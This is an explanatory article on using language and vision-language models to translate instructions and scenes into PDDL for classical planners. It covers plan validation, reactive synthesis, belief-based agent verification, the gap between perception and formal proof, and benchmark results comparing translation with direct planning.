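# Language models as translators for formally checked planners

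## What does a formally checked planner guarantee?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before acting. A classical planner takes formal descriptions of the current situation, the goal and what each action does, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. These descriptions are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998, mainly so that planners could compete on common problems. Engineers have long written the descriptions by hand, using sensors and trained classifiers to supply the facts that change from minute to minute. Many newer systems use a language model to write the descriptions, or a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text.

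Pairing a language model with a symbolic planner is attractive because it is possible to prove properties of the symbolic part. Some programs can check that a plan reaches its goal, and others can check every possible run of a decision-making program. These proofs apply only to the formal description of the task. If that description is wrong about the robot's surroundings or about what someone asked for, the proof can still succeed, and the robot will act on the wrong description.

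### The milk and the shelf

A kitchen robot is holding a carton of milk and has been told to put it on a clear shelf. The kitchen has two shelves, so three facts matter at the start: holding(milk), clear(top-shelf) and clear(bottom-shelf). A predicate, such as clear(x), is a property or relation. A fact is a predicate applied to named objects, and is true or false.

PDDL splits the task into two files. The domain file lists the predicates and the actions, and stays the same from one errand to the next:

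```
(define (domain kitchen)
  (:requirements :typing :disjunctive-preconditions)
  (:types item shelf)
  (:predicates (holding ?i - item)
               (clear ?s - shelf)
               (on ?i - item ?s - shelf))
  (:action place
    :parameters (?i - item ?s - shelf)
    :precondition (and (holding ?i) (clear ?s))
    :effect (and (on ?i ?s)
                 (not (holding ?i))
                 (not (clear ?s)))))
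```

The problem file adds the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal:

```
(define (problem put-milk-away)
  (:domain kitchen)
  (:objects milk - item
            top-shelf bottom-shelf - shelf)
  (:init (holding milk) (clear top-shelf))
  (:goal (or (on milk top-shelf)
             (on milk bottom-shelf))))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, and PDDL writes clear(top-shelf) as `(clear top-shelf)`. The word "clear" from the instruction appears in the precondition of `place`, not in the goal, and rules out any shelf that is not clear. The bottom shelf is full of jars, so the problem file omits clear(bottom-shelf). The planner then treats it as false under the closed-world assumption, by which any fact not listed as true counts as false. If somebody forgets to list a true fact, the planner treats that as false too.

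The planner returns a one-step plan from these files: `(place milk top-shelf)`. A plan for a real errand would also include driving, reaching and opening cupboards, but it would still be a list of steps like this one.

### Checking a plan against its files

A plan validator takes the two files and a plan and replays the plan on paper, so to speak. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, give the exact definition. Let M₁ be the set of starting facts and α₁ … αₙ the actions of the plan. The plan is valid if there are sets of facts M₂ … Mₙ₊₁ such that

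- each Mᵢ satisfies the precondition of αᵢ;
- Mᵢ₊₁ is Mᵢ with the facts that αᵢ deletes taken out and the facts that αᵢ adds put in;
- Mₙ₊₁ satisfies the goal.

For the milk, M₁ is {holding(milk), clear(top-shelf)}. The precondition of `place` holds, and the action turns M₁ into {on(milk, top-shelf)}, which satisfies the goal. A plan to use the bottom shelf would fail at its only step, because clear(bottom-shelf) is not in M₁.

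Checking the plan is more practical than verifying the planner. Planners are large programs tuned for speed, and as of 2020 nobody had fully verified a mainstream one, according to *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020). *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues that a validator has a much easier job, so it can be a small program that people can inspect. The best-known validator, VAL, grew out of the third International Planning Competition. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, Howey and Long (2003) say that a program could test whether a plan was valid once the competition had an agreed semantics for the planning language.

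Even a small validator can have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could treat the precondition `(P OA OB)` as satisfied by the fact `(P O AOB)`. The two refer to different objects but become the same string when the spaces are removed, so VAL could accept invalid plans. The competition's benchmark problems had never exposed this error. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs and built their own validator in Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover. They proved that it accepts a problem and a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Only its parser and command-line interface remain unproved.

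A formal check gives about the strongest assurance a plan can have, but the guarantee is conditional. The plan reaches the goal if the starting facts are true and complete and each action does what the domain file lists. The definition starts from M₁, a set of formulas, and does not refer to physical objects such as a shelf.

### Building a controller from a requirement

A plan is a fixed list of actions, so it can't adapt when a housemate puts a bowl on the top shelf while the arm is moving. Reactive synthesis instead produces a controller that chooses each action based on what the sensors report. As Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, a PDDL planner searches offline from one fixed initial state, whereas a synthesized controller must act correctly whatever its environment does within the stated assumptions.

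The engineer states the requirement in temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time. The symbol □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment". Synthesis from arbitrary formulas is doubly exponential in their length, so robotics researchers often use a restricted fragment, GR(1), in which a specification has the form *assumptions about the environment ⇒ guarantees about the robot* and the cost drops to a single exponential. For the milk it might read:

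□◇(clear_top ∨ clear_bottom) ⇒ □(place_top → clear_top) ∧ □(place_bottom → clear_bottom) ∧ □◇stored

In words: provided that some shelf comes clear again and again, the robot never sets the milk down on a shelf that is not clear, and the milk keeps ending up on a shelf. (The fragment states all its goals as things that must recur.)

Synthesis treats this as a game between the environment, which sets the sensor propositions, and the robot, which sets the actions. If the robot has a strategy that wins against every legal move of the environment, the specification is realizable, and the strategy becomes the controller. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) states that the sensor propositions correspond to the robot's perception, so clear_top is a sensor reading. The controller can handle a reading that repeatedly switches on and off, but its guarantee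 is about the reading. In *Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error*, Johnson and Kress-Gazit explain that the guarantee extends to the robot's real behaviour if its sensors and actuators are perfect. They then calculate how likely the controller is to meet its specification when sensing is imperfect.

The assumptions can also fail for reasons unrelated to sensors. An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a controller can satisfy its specification by making its own assumptions fail. For example, if the specification assumes that a shelf will always come clear again, a robot that was free to move the jars could fill both shelves permanently and meet the specification while still holding the milk. This problem matters in practice too. Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing specifications across four domains, from a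 coffee maker to a quadcopter. One way of specifying the outcomes of retried actions produced controllers that were realizable but entered cycles from which they could not reach the goal. The team now checks each strategy for such cycles before putting it on a robot. The environment can also break the assumptions during a run. *INPROVF* (2025) addresses this case by using a language model to repair the controllers.

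### Checking what an agent believes

Model checking explores every possible run of a model or program to test whether a property always holds. The clearest account of what a proof about an autonomous system can and cannot cover comes from applying model checking to a robot's decision-making program.

The programs in question follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent has a store of beliefs, which are facts it uses to choose actions, whether or not they are true of the world. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. GWENDOLEN is a programming language for such agents. A GWENDOLEN program consists largely of plans with a trigger, a guard and a body, and one for the kitchen would look roughly like this:

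```
+!store(milk) : { B holding(milk), B clear(S) } <- place(milk, S);
```

When the agent acquires the goal of storing the milk, it places the milk on a shelf S if it believes that it is holding the milk and that S is clear. The agent's interpreter regularly polls the sensors and adds or removes beliefs to match the readings.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out to verify programs of this kind. The traditional safety property is

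□¬bad

meaning that nothing bad ever happens. To prove it, one needs a model of everything that could make something bad happen: motors, weather, people. They prove a different property:

□**B**¬bad

which they gloss as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". (Symbol by symbol, it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, which is slightly stronger. Where the absence of a belief counts as disbelief, the two readings come to the same.) Goals change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇**B** good: the agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded.

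The checking tool, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's actual program rather than a simplified model of it. It uses a special Java virtual machine that can return to any choice and try the alternative. Because the program reacts to its sensors, the check requires a substitute for the world. Dennis and colleagues first go through the code and list every percept (a piece of incoming information that becomes a belief) that could arrive. They then write a dummy environment that supplies percepts at random. AJPF follows every branch of each random choice, so it eventually tries all the combinations. The dummy environment does not model physics or what is likely to happen.

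In the first example, a rescue robot searches a three-by-three grid for a buried person. At each step it either perceives a human or does not. AJPF proved that if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. It also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares.

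Neither result puts a real person in front of a real robot. For that the researchers use assume-guarantee reasoning: prove a property of one component, state as an explicit assumption what the other components must do, and combine the two by logic. The assumption they call correct_sensors runs:

**B** human ⇔ the robot and the human are in the same square

A matching assumption, correct_movement, links the robot's belief about its position to its actual position. If the human also stays put, it follows that the robot eventually finds the human. A theorem prover confirmed this for the small grid. The proof fails without the assumption that the human does not move, and Dennis and colleagues consider it a strength of the method that the theorem has to state this assumption explicitly. Assume-guarantee reasoning can also combine results about different agents. They proved separately that the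 searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that a second robot, on receiving such a message, comes to believe that it has freed the person. The assumption that messages arrive links the two results.

The method is useful for code that was not written as a demonstration. The same team applied it to a program that controls satellites flying in formation and switches fuel lines when a thruster breaks. This code had already run in simulation and on a hardware test rig, but model checking still found cases the program did not cover, such as a report of a newly broken thruster arriving after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for these cases.

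Checking also takes a lot of computation. With *n* independent yes-or-no percepts, there are 2ⁿ combinations each time the agent acts. Checking a satellite whose thrusters never failed took ten seconds and involved 33 states. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took an hour and nineteen minutes and involved 16,609 states. For a stronger property, the team had to let only one thruster fail, because the full version grew too large to build in reasonable time. Most of the satellite runs therefore covered all combinations of a list that the researchers had cut down, though they publish the list with each result.

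### Why they stopped at belief

□**B**¬bad can partly be seen as a weaker theorem that people settled for because □¬bad was too hard to prove. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) first give a practical reason, which is that nobody can ever have a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. A proof of □¬bad would therefore be a proof about a model, with its assumptions hidden in the model's code. Proof methods also scale badly. For that reason, Fisher told Muehlhauser in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, the intention is to keep the verified agent as small as possible and to leave even the planning to separate modules underneath it.

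Their other reason is that, as a matter of principle, they want to judge the agent roughly as one judges a person. Someone who considers all the information they have and competently makes the safest choice has behaved safely, even if the information was wrong. On this view, a robot that knowingly does something dangerous is different from, and worse than, one that blunders into danger, and □**B**¬bad is the property that separates them. A rescue robot that misses a survivor under the rubble is not incorrect, because it did the best it could with the information it had. They have certification in mind. Safety arguments for aircraft usually just assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but if a program is in control, one can check that assumption.

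The comparison with pilots is fair but incomplete, because aviation authorities test a pilot's eyesight as well as considering their intentions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that machines need an equivalent test. They distinguish whether a system makes only correct choices given its beliefs from how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. They state that their article deals only with the choices, which leaves the beliefs for others to check.

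### The perception gap

In the kitchen example, suppose a glass bowl is on the top shelf. The classifier that processes the robot's camera images fails to detect it and labels the shelf as clear. The belief clear(top-shelf) is added to the store, so the plan's guard is satisfied. The arm then swings up, and the carton knocks the bowl to the floor.

Let *bad* be "the robot sets the milk down on a shelf that is not clear", judged at the moment of choosing. With the bottom shelf still full of jars, there are four cases:

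| Top shelf in fact | Agent believes it clear? | What the robot does | □**B**¬bad | □¬bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Yes | Stores the milk | Holds | Holds |
| Bowl on it | No | Keeps the milk | Holds | Holds |
| Clear | No | Keeps the milk | Holds | Holds |
| Bowl on it | Yes | Breaks the bowl | Holds | Fails |

The proved property holds in every row, including the one with the broken glass. AJPF explores every combination of percepts, including the wrong ones, but this varies only the second column (what the agent believes). It tries the run in which the agent believes the shelf is clear and the run in which it does not, and finds the agent's choice sensible in both. It cannot detect a false belief because the dummy environment does not represent the first column (the actual state of the shelf).

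With a touch sensor, the agent could come to believe, after the fact, that it had hit something. A property such as "the agent never believes it has had a collision" would then fail in the model checker, because one branch would include that percept. Fisher, Dennis and Webster ran into this problem with a satellite that has to stay on a path. They could not prove that it always believes it is on the path, but they could prove that once it believes it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. Whether the satellite notices that it has left depends on its sensors, and needs a separate argument.

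The other checks miss the bowl in the same way. If the problem file contains `(clear top-shelf)`, a validator will pass the plan, even if the validator has a machine-checked proof of correctness. If `clear_top` is set to true, the synthesized controller may place the milk without violating its specification.

What would rule out the broken bowl is an assumption of the correct_sensors kind, for every shelf *s*:

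□(**B** clear(*s*) ⇒ clear(*s*))

The agent places the milk only on a shelf it believes is clear, so if those beliefs are always correct, it never chooses a full shelf. Safety doesn't require the agent to recognize every clear shelf, but without that ability it may never put the milk down. The logic is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in justifying the assumption that a shelf is clear whenever the agent believes it is, which depends on the camera, the kitchen and the software that turns pixels into facts.

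The perception gap is the difference between a proof about what an agent believes and a claim about the world, and it stays open when a learned component supplies the beliefs. With a simple sensor, an engineer can sometimes close the gap by analysing the device, but a learned component has only examples of right answers and no specification to analyse it against. Demonstrations can easily hide the gap. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) used AJPF to prove that a driverless taxi facing an unavoidable crash always picks the obstacle that will do the least damage. The taxi's beliefs about damage came from a simulated grid that labelled each obstacle low, moderate or high. On a real road, a perception system would have to assign those labels by observing the obstacles.

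For years, a trained classifier supplied these facts. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) design a robot for nuclear sites in which a BDI agent makes the executive decisions and neural networks do only narrow jobs such as vision classification. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) write an assume-guarantee contract for each module of a robot and expect different evidence for different modules, such as formal verification for a planner and testing for a machine-learning component. The assumption about the shelf is then supported by a measured error rate, and everything that depends on it is supported by proof. A language model now often does the classifier's job, and in many systems it writes the goal as well as the facts.

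## How does a language model turn an instruction into a planning problem?

The simplest case starts from text. A person describes the situation and the goal in words, a language model translates the description into a PDDL problem file, and a classical planner works out what to do. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early form of this method. It treated PDDL as another foreign language and used GPT-4 to translate the task into it, but left the planning to the classical planner because GPT-4 translated well and planned badly.

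### From a sentence to a problem file

LLM+P starts with a domain file that an expert has written by hand. Suppose the kitchen robot has such a file, whose only action is `place`, and someone types: "You are holding the milk. The top shelf is clear and the bottom shelf is full of jars. Put the milk on a clear shelf."

1. The system builds a prompt. In LLM+P this contains the new description and a worked example, which is another description from the same domain with its correct problem file. Many later systems also put the domain file in the prompt, so that the model has the list of predicates in front of it.
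2. The model chooses the objects and their types. Here it needs the milk and the two shelves. It can leave out the jars, because the planner only needs to know that their shelf is not clear.
3. The model writes the initial facts, holding(milk) and clear(top-shelf). The domain has no predicate for "full of jars", so the correct translation of that phrase is to leave clear(bottom-shelf) out.
4. The model writes the goal, which is that the milk is on one shelf or the other. A word-for-word translation would fail at this point. It would ask for the milk to be on a shelf that is clear, and no plan can achieve that, because putting the milk down makes the shelf no longer clear.
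5. The planner reads both files and searches. If it finds a plan, here `(place milk top-shelf)`, the model turns the plan back into English, or the system passes it to the robot's controllers.

Including a worked example in the prompt can prevent errors in the problem file. Liu and colleagues described a stack of five blocks, with b5 at the top, then b3, b4 and b2, and b1 on the table, and gave a new arrangement as the goal. When they asked GPT-4 for the problem file without an example, the syntax looked right, but the file used a predicate called `empty` for the robot's free arm, where the domain has `arm-empty`, and omitted the fact that b1 was on the table. A planner rejects the first error immediately because the domain doesn't declare `empty`. The omission is harder to spot. Under the closed-world assumption, b1 would be neither on the table nor on another block, so no action could pick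 it up and the planner would find no plan. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file from which the planner produced a twelve-step plan.

GPT-4 also tried to plan this task by itself. Its fourth move put b2 on top of b5, where it had already put b3.

Liu and colleagues then ran both methods on seven domains from past planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest.

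| Domain | GPT-4 planning alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 30 | 90 |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50 | 100 |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25 | 85 |
| Termes (building structures from blocks) | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15 | 90 |

The results in both columns come from prompts that included a worked example. Without one, LLM+P solved no tasks in any domain. The planner had 200 seconds for each task. A setting that guarantees the shortest plan finished only 20% of the cocktail tasks in time, while a setting without that guarantee solved all of them.

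The descriptions in tests like these make translation easier because they go through the scene in order, often with one short clause for each fact ("b2 is on top of b1"). *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025), a survey of about 80 papers, found that current methods depend on users specifying each fact in detail, but someone who tells a robot to put the milk away specifies hardly any facts.

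### Translating only the goal

In some applications the model doesn't need to write the starting facts. A video game holds an exact record of its own state, so a program can copy the initial facts from it, and only the goal has to come from a person. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) study this case in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They work at Filuta AI, which uses planning to test games, and wanted testers to be able to state a test goal in ordinary English.

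Employees of the company wrote 90 goals for eight domains, four from planning competitions and four modelled on video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the domain files. The researchers chose the set so that PDDL could express 45 of the goals in the given domain but not the other 45. The prompt contained the domain file, a list of objects, the goal in English, and instructions to return either a PDDL goal or a short explanation beginning "Goal cannot be expressed".

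All six models date from 2025 and scored above 92%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 96%, ahead of the larger and slower Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94%. GPT-4.1 scored lowest but answered in 1.6 seconds on average, compared with nearly 16 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most common error was the false positive, where the model returned a PDDL goal for a request that the domain cannot express. In the kitchen, for example, someone might ask for the milk to go on the coldest shelf. The domain has no predicate for temperature, so the model should say that the request can't be expressed. If it returns `(on milk top-shelf)` instead, the planner will find a good plan for a different request.

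Each model made between two and four of these errors on the 45 inexpressible goals, for a total of 18 across all models. The models also produced nine false negatives, declining goals they could have translated, and one answer with invalid syntax. The remaining errors, about five in 270 attempts at expressible goals, were well-formed goals with the wrong meaning. On this evidence, the models of 2025 were very good at translating requests that fitted the domain and somewhat worse at noticing when a request did not fit. A working system's error rate would therefore depend on how often its users ask for things outside the domain, which can't be estimated from a test set deliberately split in half between expressible and inexpressible goals. The scoring was also lenient on the inexpressible goals, because any refusal counted as correct and nobody checked the models' reasons.

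The prompt had a large effect. False positives were frequent with an earlier version, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request. They also included the whole problem file at first, but accuracy fell when the file listed many initial facts. The final prompt includes only the objects from that file, so the model translates the goal without information about the current state of the game.

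### Other ways to write the file

The obvious method, writing the whole file in one go, is usually not the best. The broadest comparison, *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* (Kagitha, Sun and colleagues, 2026), sorts the published methods by how many intermediate texts a model writes between the English description and the plan. At level 0, the model writes the plan itself. At level 1, it writes PDDL and a planner finds the plan. At level 2, it writes another text before the PDDL, such as an English outline, a Python program or a first draft of the PDDL. Level 3 adds one more text.

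They tested a dozen such pipelines on four open-weight models with between 32 and 117 billion parameters. The task was harder than in LLM+P because the models also had to write the domain file, using an English description and a list of the actions with their parameters. A validator then checked each plan against reference files. The main results cover eight model-domain pairs, since each model was tested on two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics (delivering packages), with 100 problems in each domain.

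With a single call to the model, the planner gave no clear benefit. Writing PDDL beat direct planning in five of the eight pairings and lost in three. With one more text in between, the best pipeline beat direct planning in all eight. It mattered a great deal what that text was:

- An English outline made the results worse in every pairing.
- A free-form Python simulation of the task changed little, though it sometimes helped.
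- A Python wrapper for PDDL helped consistently. This is a library in which each PDDL action becomes a Python function that returns its preconditions and effects. The reasoning behind it is that models have seen far more Python than PDDL.
- A second draft of the PDDL, written after the model had received the planner's error messages, helped about as much as the wrapper.

The library can convert the wrapper's code into PDDL mechanically, but this worked badly. With the model QwQ-32B on Blocksworld, it led to correct plans 16% of the time, compared with 68% when the same model read its own Python and wrote the PDDL itself. The models kept breaking the library's conventions, for example by treating a dictionary of blocks as a list. Such mistakes make a strict converter fail, but a language model can still write correct PDDL from the flawed code. The Python therefore seems to help mainly as a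 draft in a familiar language, with its formal precision contributing little.

Kagitha and colleagues also checked whether the second text helped only because it gave the models another try. They had the models write two PDDL files independently and counted a success if either worked. This did worse than revising a single file in all but one case.

Long descriptions cause a different kind of error, which Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce by divide and conquer in *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* The model first writes the header and the list of objects. The system then splits the description into sentences and gives them to the model one at a time, along with an account of the domain. The model writes one line of PDDL for each sentence, and the system joins the lines. On problems with 100 blocks, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight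 model with 32 billion parameters, from 30% to 100%. When the model had written the whole file at once, most of its failed files contained initial facts that the description did not support, and more than half lacked part of the goal.

In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had the model build the problem by calling a planning library instead of writing the file itself. The library stores the problem and offers operations such as declaring an object, declaring an initial fact or undoing the last step. It rejects a call that mentions an undeclared object or gives a predicate the wrong number of arguments. They tested two open-weight models on 2,550 problems from three domains, all described in templated English. When the models wrote PDDL directly, 7.1% and 5.5% of their files had a missing or extra declaration. With the library,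 the rates fell to 0.24% and 0.59%.

Small steps may not explain the accuracy, because one of the two models often declared an entire problem in a single call, and runs that included such a call were still accurate 99.5% of the time. Saraiva and Kirste attribute the accuracy mostly to the library's checks, though they acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate the cause. The remaining errors were mostly extra or missing initial facts, which the library cannot detect because a false fact about a declared object is still well formed.

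### The case for letting the model plan

Direct planning, in which the language model chooses the actions itself, has improved a lot since LLM+P. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 30% of the Blocksworld tasks this way. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024), GPT-4o produced 33 correct plans out of 100 when planning directly and 60 when it wrote PDDL for a planner. Saraiva and Kirste cite 2025 tests by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp in which GPT-5 reached 94% on Blocksworld by planning directly. The problem sets differ, so the trend is only approximate, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

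Much of the change came with reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In Huang and Zhang's tests, GPT-4o and its smaller version did better with the planner than without it, but o3-mini, an early reasoning model that already planned well on its own, did not. Better prompting can also raise the scores. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) presents a prompting method with which models planning on their own beat earlier methods and human participants on standard benchmarks.

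Direct planning also has practical advantages. Nobody has to write a domain file, and the model can use the whole request, including parts that no predicate covers. A robot that plans directly can at least try to find the coldest shelf. For half of the goals in the game-testing study, a pipeline could do no better than decline.

However, the high scores do not carry over well to other domains. GPT-5 scored 94% on Blocksworld but 41% on Rovers, a domain about exploration vehicles, in the same tests. Familiar wording also helps. Huang and Zhang also used a version of Blocksworld that replaces the usual names with unfamiliar ones but keeps the same logic. On this version, GPT-4o found no correct plans by itself, but 70 out of 100 when it wrote PDDL.

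### What happens as the problems grow

The strongest evidence for keeping the planner comes from large problems. Jiang and colleagues built Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks, and 100 blocks can be arranged in about 10^165 ways. By 30 blocks, all three models in their first round of tests scored 20% or lower when planning directly. When the models translated the problems for a planner instead, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks, and Qwen2.5-Coder stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks and then dropped sharply. Kagitha and colleagues saw the same pattern up to 50 blocks, where direct planning fell to zero and writing PDDL in one step lost no more than 20 points.

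Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to write. The number of facts in a problem file grows roughly in proportion to the length of the description, while the number of possible states grows exponentially. A model acting as translator has to write only the facts, and the planner searches the states.

Blocksworld is easier than the figure of 10^165 makes it sound. Anyone can solve any problem in it by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up. That takes at most four actions per block, so 100 blocks need no more than 400. Only finding the shortest plan requires a real search. When a model fails at 30 blocks, it has probably lost track of where the blocks are.

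The perfect score also needs qualification, because at these sizes the planner often crashed before it found a plan. Jiang and colleagues instead compared each problem file with a reference file and counted an exact match as a success, so their result at 100 blocks measures only the translation. They are right that a correct file for a solvable problem has a valid plan, but a robot would still need a planner that could find it.

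The same paper contains the best argument against plain translation. In the usual benchmarks, each clause of the description becomes one line of PDDL, but people rarely talk like that. They say that the first stack has *n* blocks, all odd, with the numbers increasing from top to bottom, or that every even-numbered shelf in a warehouse is clear. Jiang and colleagues call problems of this kind unraveling problems. Adding one digit to *n* makes the sentence one character longer and the PDDL file about ten times longer, so the file grows exponentially with the length of the text.

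On these descriptions, direct planning scored almost nothing, and translation accuracy fell sharply even for models that had been perfect before. Divide and conquer no longer helped, because one sentence stood for hundreds of facts. The study instead had the model write a short Python program that prints the problem file. This brought Gemini 3 Flash back to 100% on Blocksworld. Qwen2.5-Coder improved too, but still got worse as the problems grew. A later version of the study added three more domains and a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Plain translation got worse there too, and the generator programs again did better than it on large problems.

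A generator program can be wrong even when its output looks correct. In a domain about serving sandwiches to children at three tables, the correct program seats child 1 at the third table with children 22 and up. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a program that instead divided the children into equal groups starting from child 1. The seating facts it produces are all well formed, but some put a child at the wrong table.

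### Agents without a planner

Many current systems wrap a language model in a loop that lets it act, observe the result and try again, without using a planner. Their developers often claim that this loop produces real planning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They wrote 50 tasks, ten of them unsolvable, in PDDL across five domains, then translated the tasks into English and gave the models only the English. They used the hidden PDDL to check whether each action was possible and whether the goal was reached.

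Offline, the models had to return a complete plan or declare the task unsolvable. Online, they acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any time, but a single impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline, while no model got beyond 40% online.

That result is odd, because acting online should never be harder than planning offline. An agent can read the task, make the same plan it would have made offline and carry it out, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the step limit is normally high enough for this. The agents did worse online because they mostly acted without looking. Most failed attempts ended when the agent tried an impossible action. Elaborate prompting used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a plain request and brought no clear gain.

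None of these tests had a model write PDDL for a planner, so they measure how far direct planning falls short but not whether a pipeline would have done better on the same tasks. Performance also varied more between models than between prompts or agent designs, and one of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025. Stronger models may well score higher. The same caution applies to the scaling study, whose newest models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are the fast, cheap models in their families.

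Accuracy is therefore no longer a good reason to use a planner for short tasks in familiar domains. It is still a good reason for large problems, as long as the model writes a generator program when the description is compressed. Another reason to keep the planner is that it requires a domain file and a problem file, which a validator needs to check a plan from any source, including a language model. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues could identify each impossible action because they had written the PDDL beforehand. A household robot that plans directly has no such files, so a validator cannot check its plan.

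The agents and offline planners recognized fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. A complete classical planner, given enough time, can prove that no plan exists, which is useful to someone instructing a robot. But the proof applies only to the formal file. Because b1 was missing from the table in GPT-4's first translation, a planner would correctly conclude that the problem had no solution, although twelve steps were enough to rearrange the actual blocks.

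## How does a vision-language model turn a scene into facts?

When the input is text, the person describing the scene has already chosen which facts to mention. A photograph shows everything in view, including the milk, the jars, both shelves and the wall, so the system itself has to decide that holding(milk) is true and clear(bottom-shelf) is false. Researchers use the term "grounding" for deciding from an image or other observation which facts hold. A trained classifier handles only the categories it was trained on, whereas a vision-language model can attempt any predicate that can be put into words.

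### Writing the file or answering questions

One method extends LLM+P from text to pictures. A vision-language model receives one or more photographs, the instruction and the domain file, and writes the whole problem file. The planner then runs once.

The other method never asks the model for PDDL. It asks one yes-or-no question per fact:

1. A program combines the listed objects with the predicates in every way their types allow. The kitchen domain gives five possible facts: holding(milk), and clear(x) and on(milk, x) for each of the two shelves.
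2. A template turns each fact into a question, such as "Is the top shelf clear?", and the model answers from the current image.
3. The facts with a "yes" become the initial state, and the planner finds a plan.
4. Before each action, the model answers questions about its preconditions. For `place`, these are whether the robot is holding the milk and whether the shelf is clear.
5. After the action, the model answers questions about its effects, such as whether the milk is now on the shelf.
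6. If any answer differs from what the plan predicts, the system goes back to step 2 and makes a new plan.

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested this second method at length. Because the method repeats its questions, the system can notice that the robot has dropped the carton. In a Blocksworld simulator where one action in ten failed at random, the best model solved about as many tasks as it did without failures.

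The drawback is that this can take many questions. Five are enough for the milk example, but in ViPlan's version of Blocksworld, six blocks in four columns give 84 possible facts to ask about, even after excluding impossible ones such as a block resting on itself.

### Silence counts as "no"

Because of the closed-world assumption, a problem file can't record that the model was unsure or that the camera was pointing elsewhere. When a model overlooks a true fact, the planner treats that fact as false and relies on this error as much as on anything else in the file.

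The harm from a missing fact depends on how the preconditions in the domain file are worded. In the kitchen domain, `place` requires `(clear ?s)`. If the model omits clear(top-shelf), the planner finds no usable shelf and the robot keeps holding the milk. Suppose `place` instead required `(not (occupied ?s))`. The two versions behave identically when the facts are right. But if the model fails to notice the glass bowl, it omits occupied(top-shelf), the planner treats the shelf as free, and the robot breaks the bowl.

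Real domains contain both kinds of precondition. In ViPlan's household domain, the robot can place something inside a container only if the container is open, and can open a container only if it is not already open.

A missing object is worse than a missing fact, because the file can't contain any facts about it. A PDDL condition that begins "for every object" covers only the objects on the list. An engineer might prefer to have a program work out clear(top-shelf) by checking that no listed object is on the shelf, but if the bowl is not on the list, the program will mark the shelf as clear.

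The question method keeps the model from silently omitting facts about listed objects, because it has to answer every question. The method still needs a list of objects, which the benchmark supplies in ViPlan.

### Grounding against direct planning

ViPlan compares grounding with direct planning on two sets of 75 simulated tasks. The Blocksworld tasks use photorealistic pictures of three to six coloured blocks, all in full view. In the household tasks, such as sorting books or cleaning out drawers, the robot sees only what is in front of its camera, and the shortest solutions range from 4 to 15 actions. The simulator gives both methods the facts about hidden objects, as truth values for the symbolic planner and as sentences for a model that plans directly.

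Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and kept the five best-scoring ones, which have 27 to 78 billion parameters. They ran each model with four variants of grounding and four of direct planning. The direct planners also worked step by step. The model received an image, chose an action, received a note if the action had failed, and chose again. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

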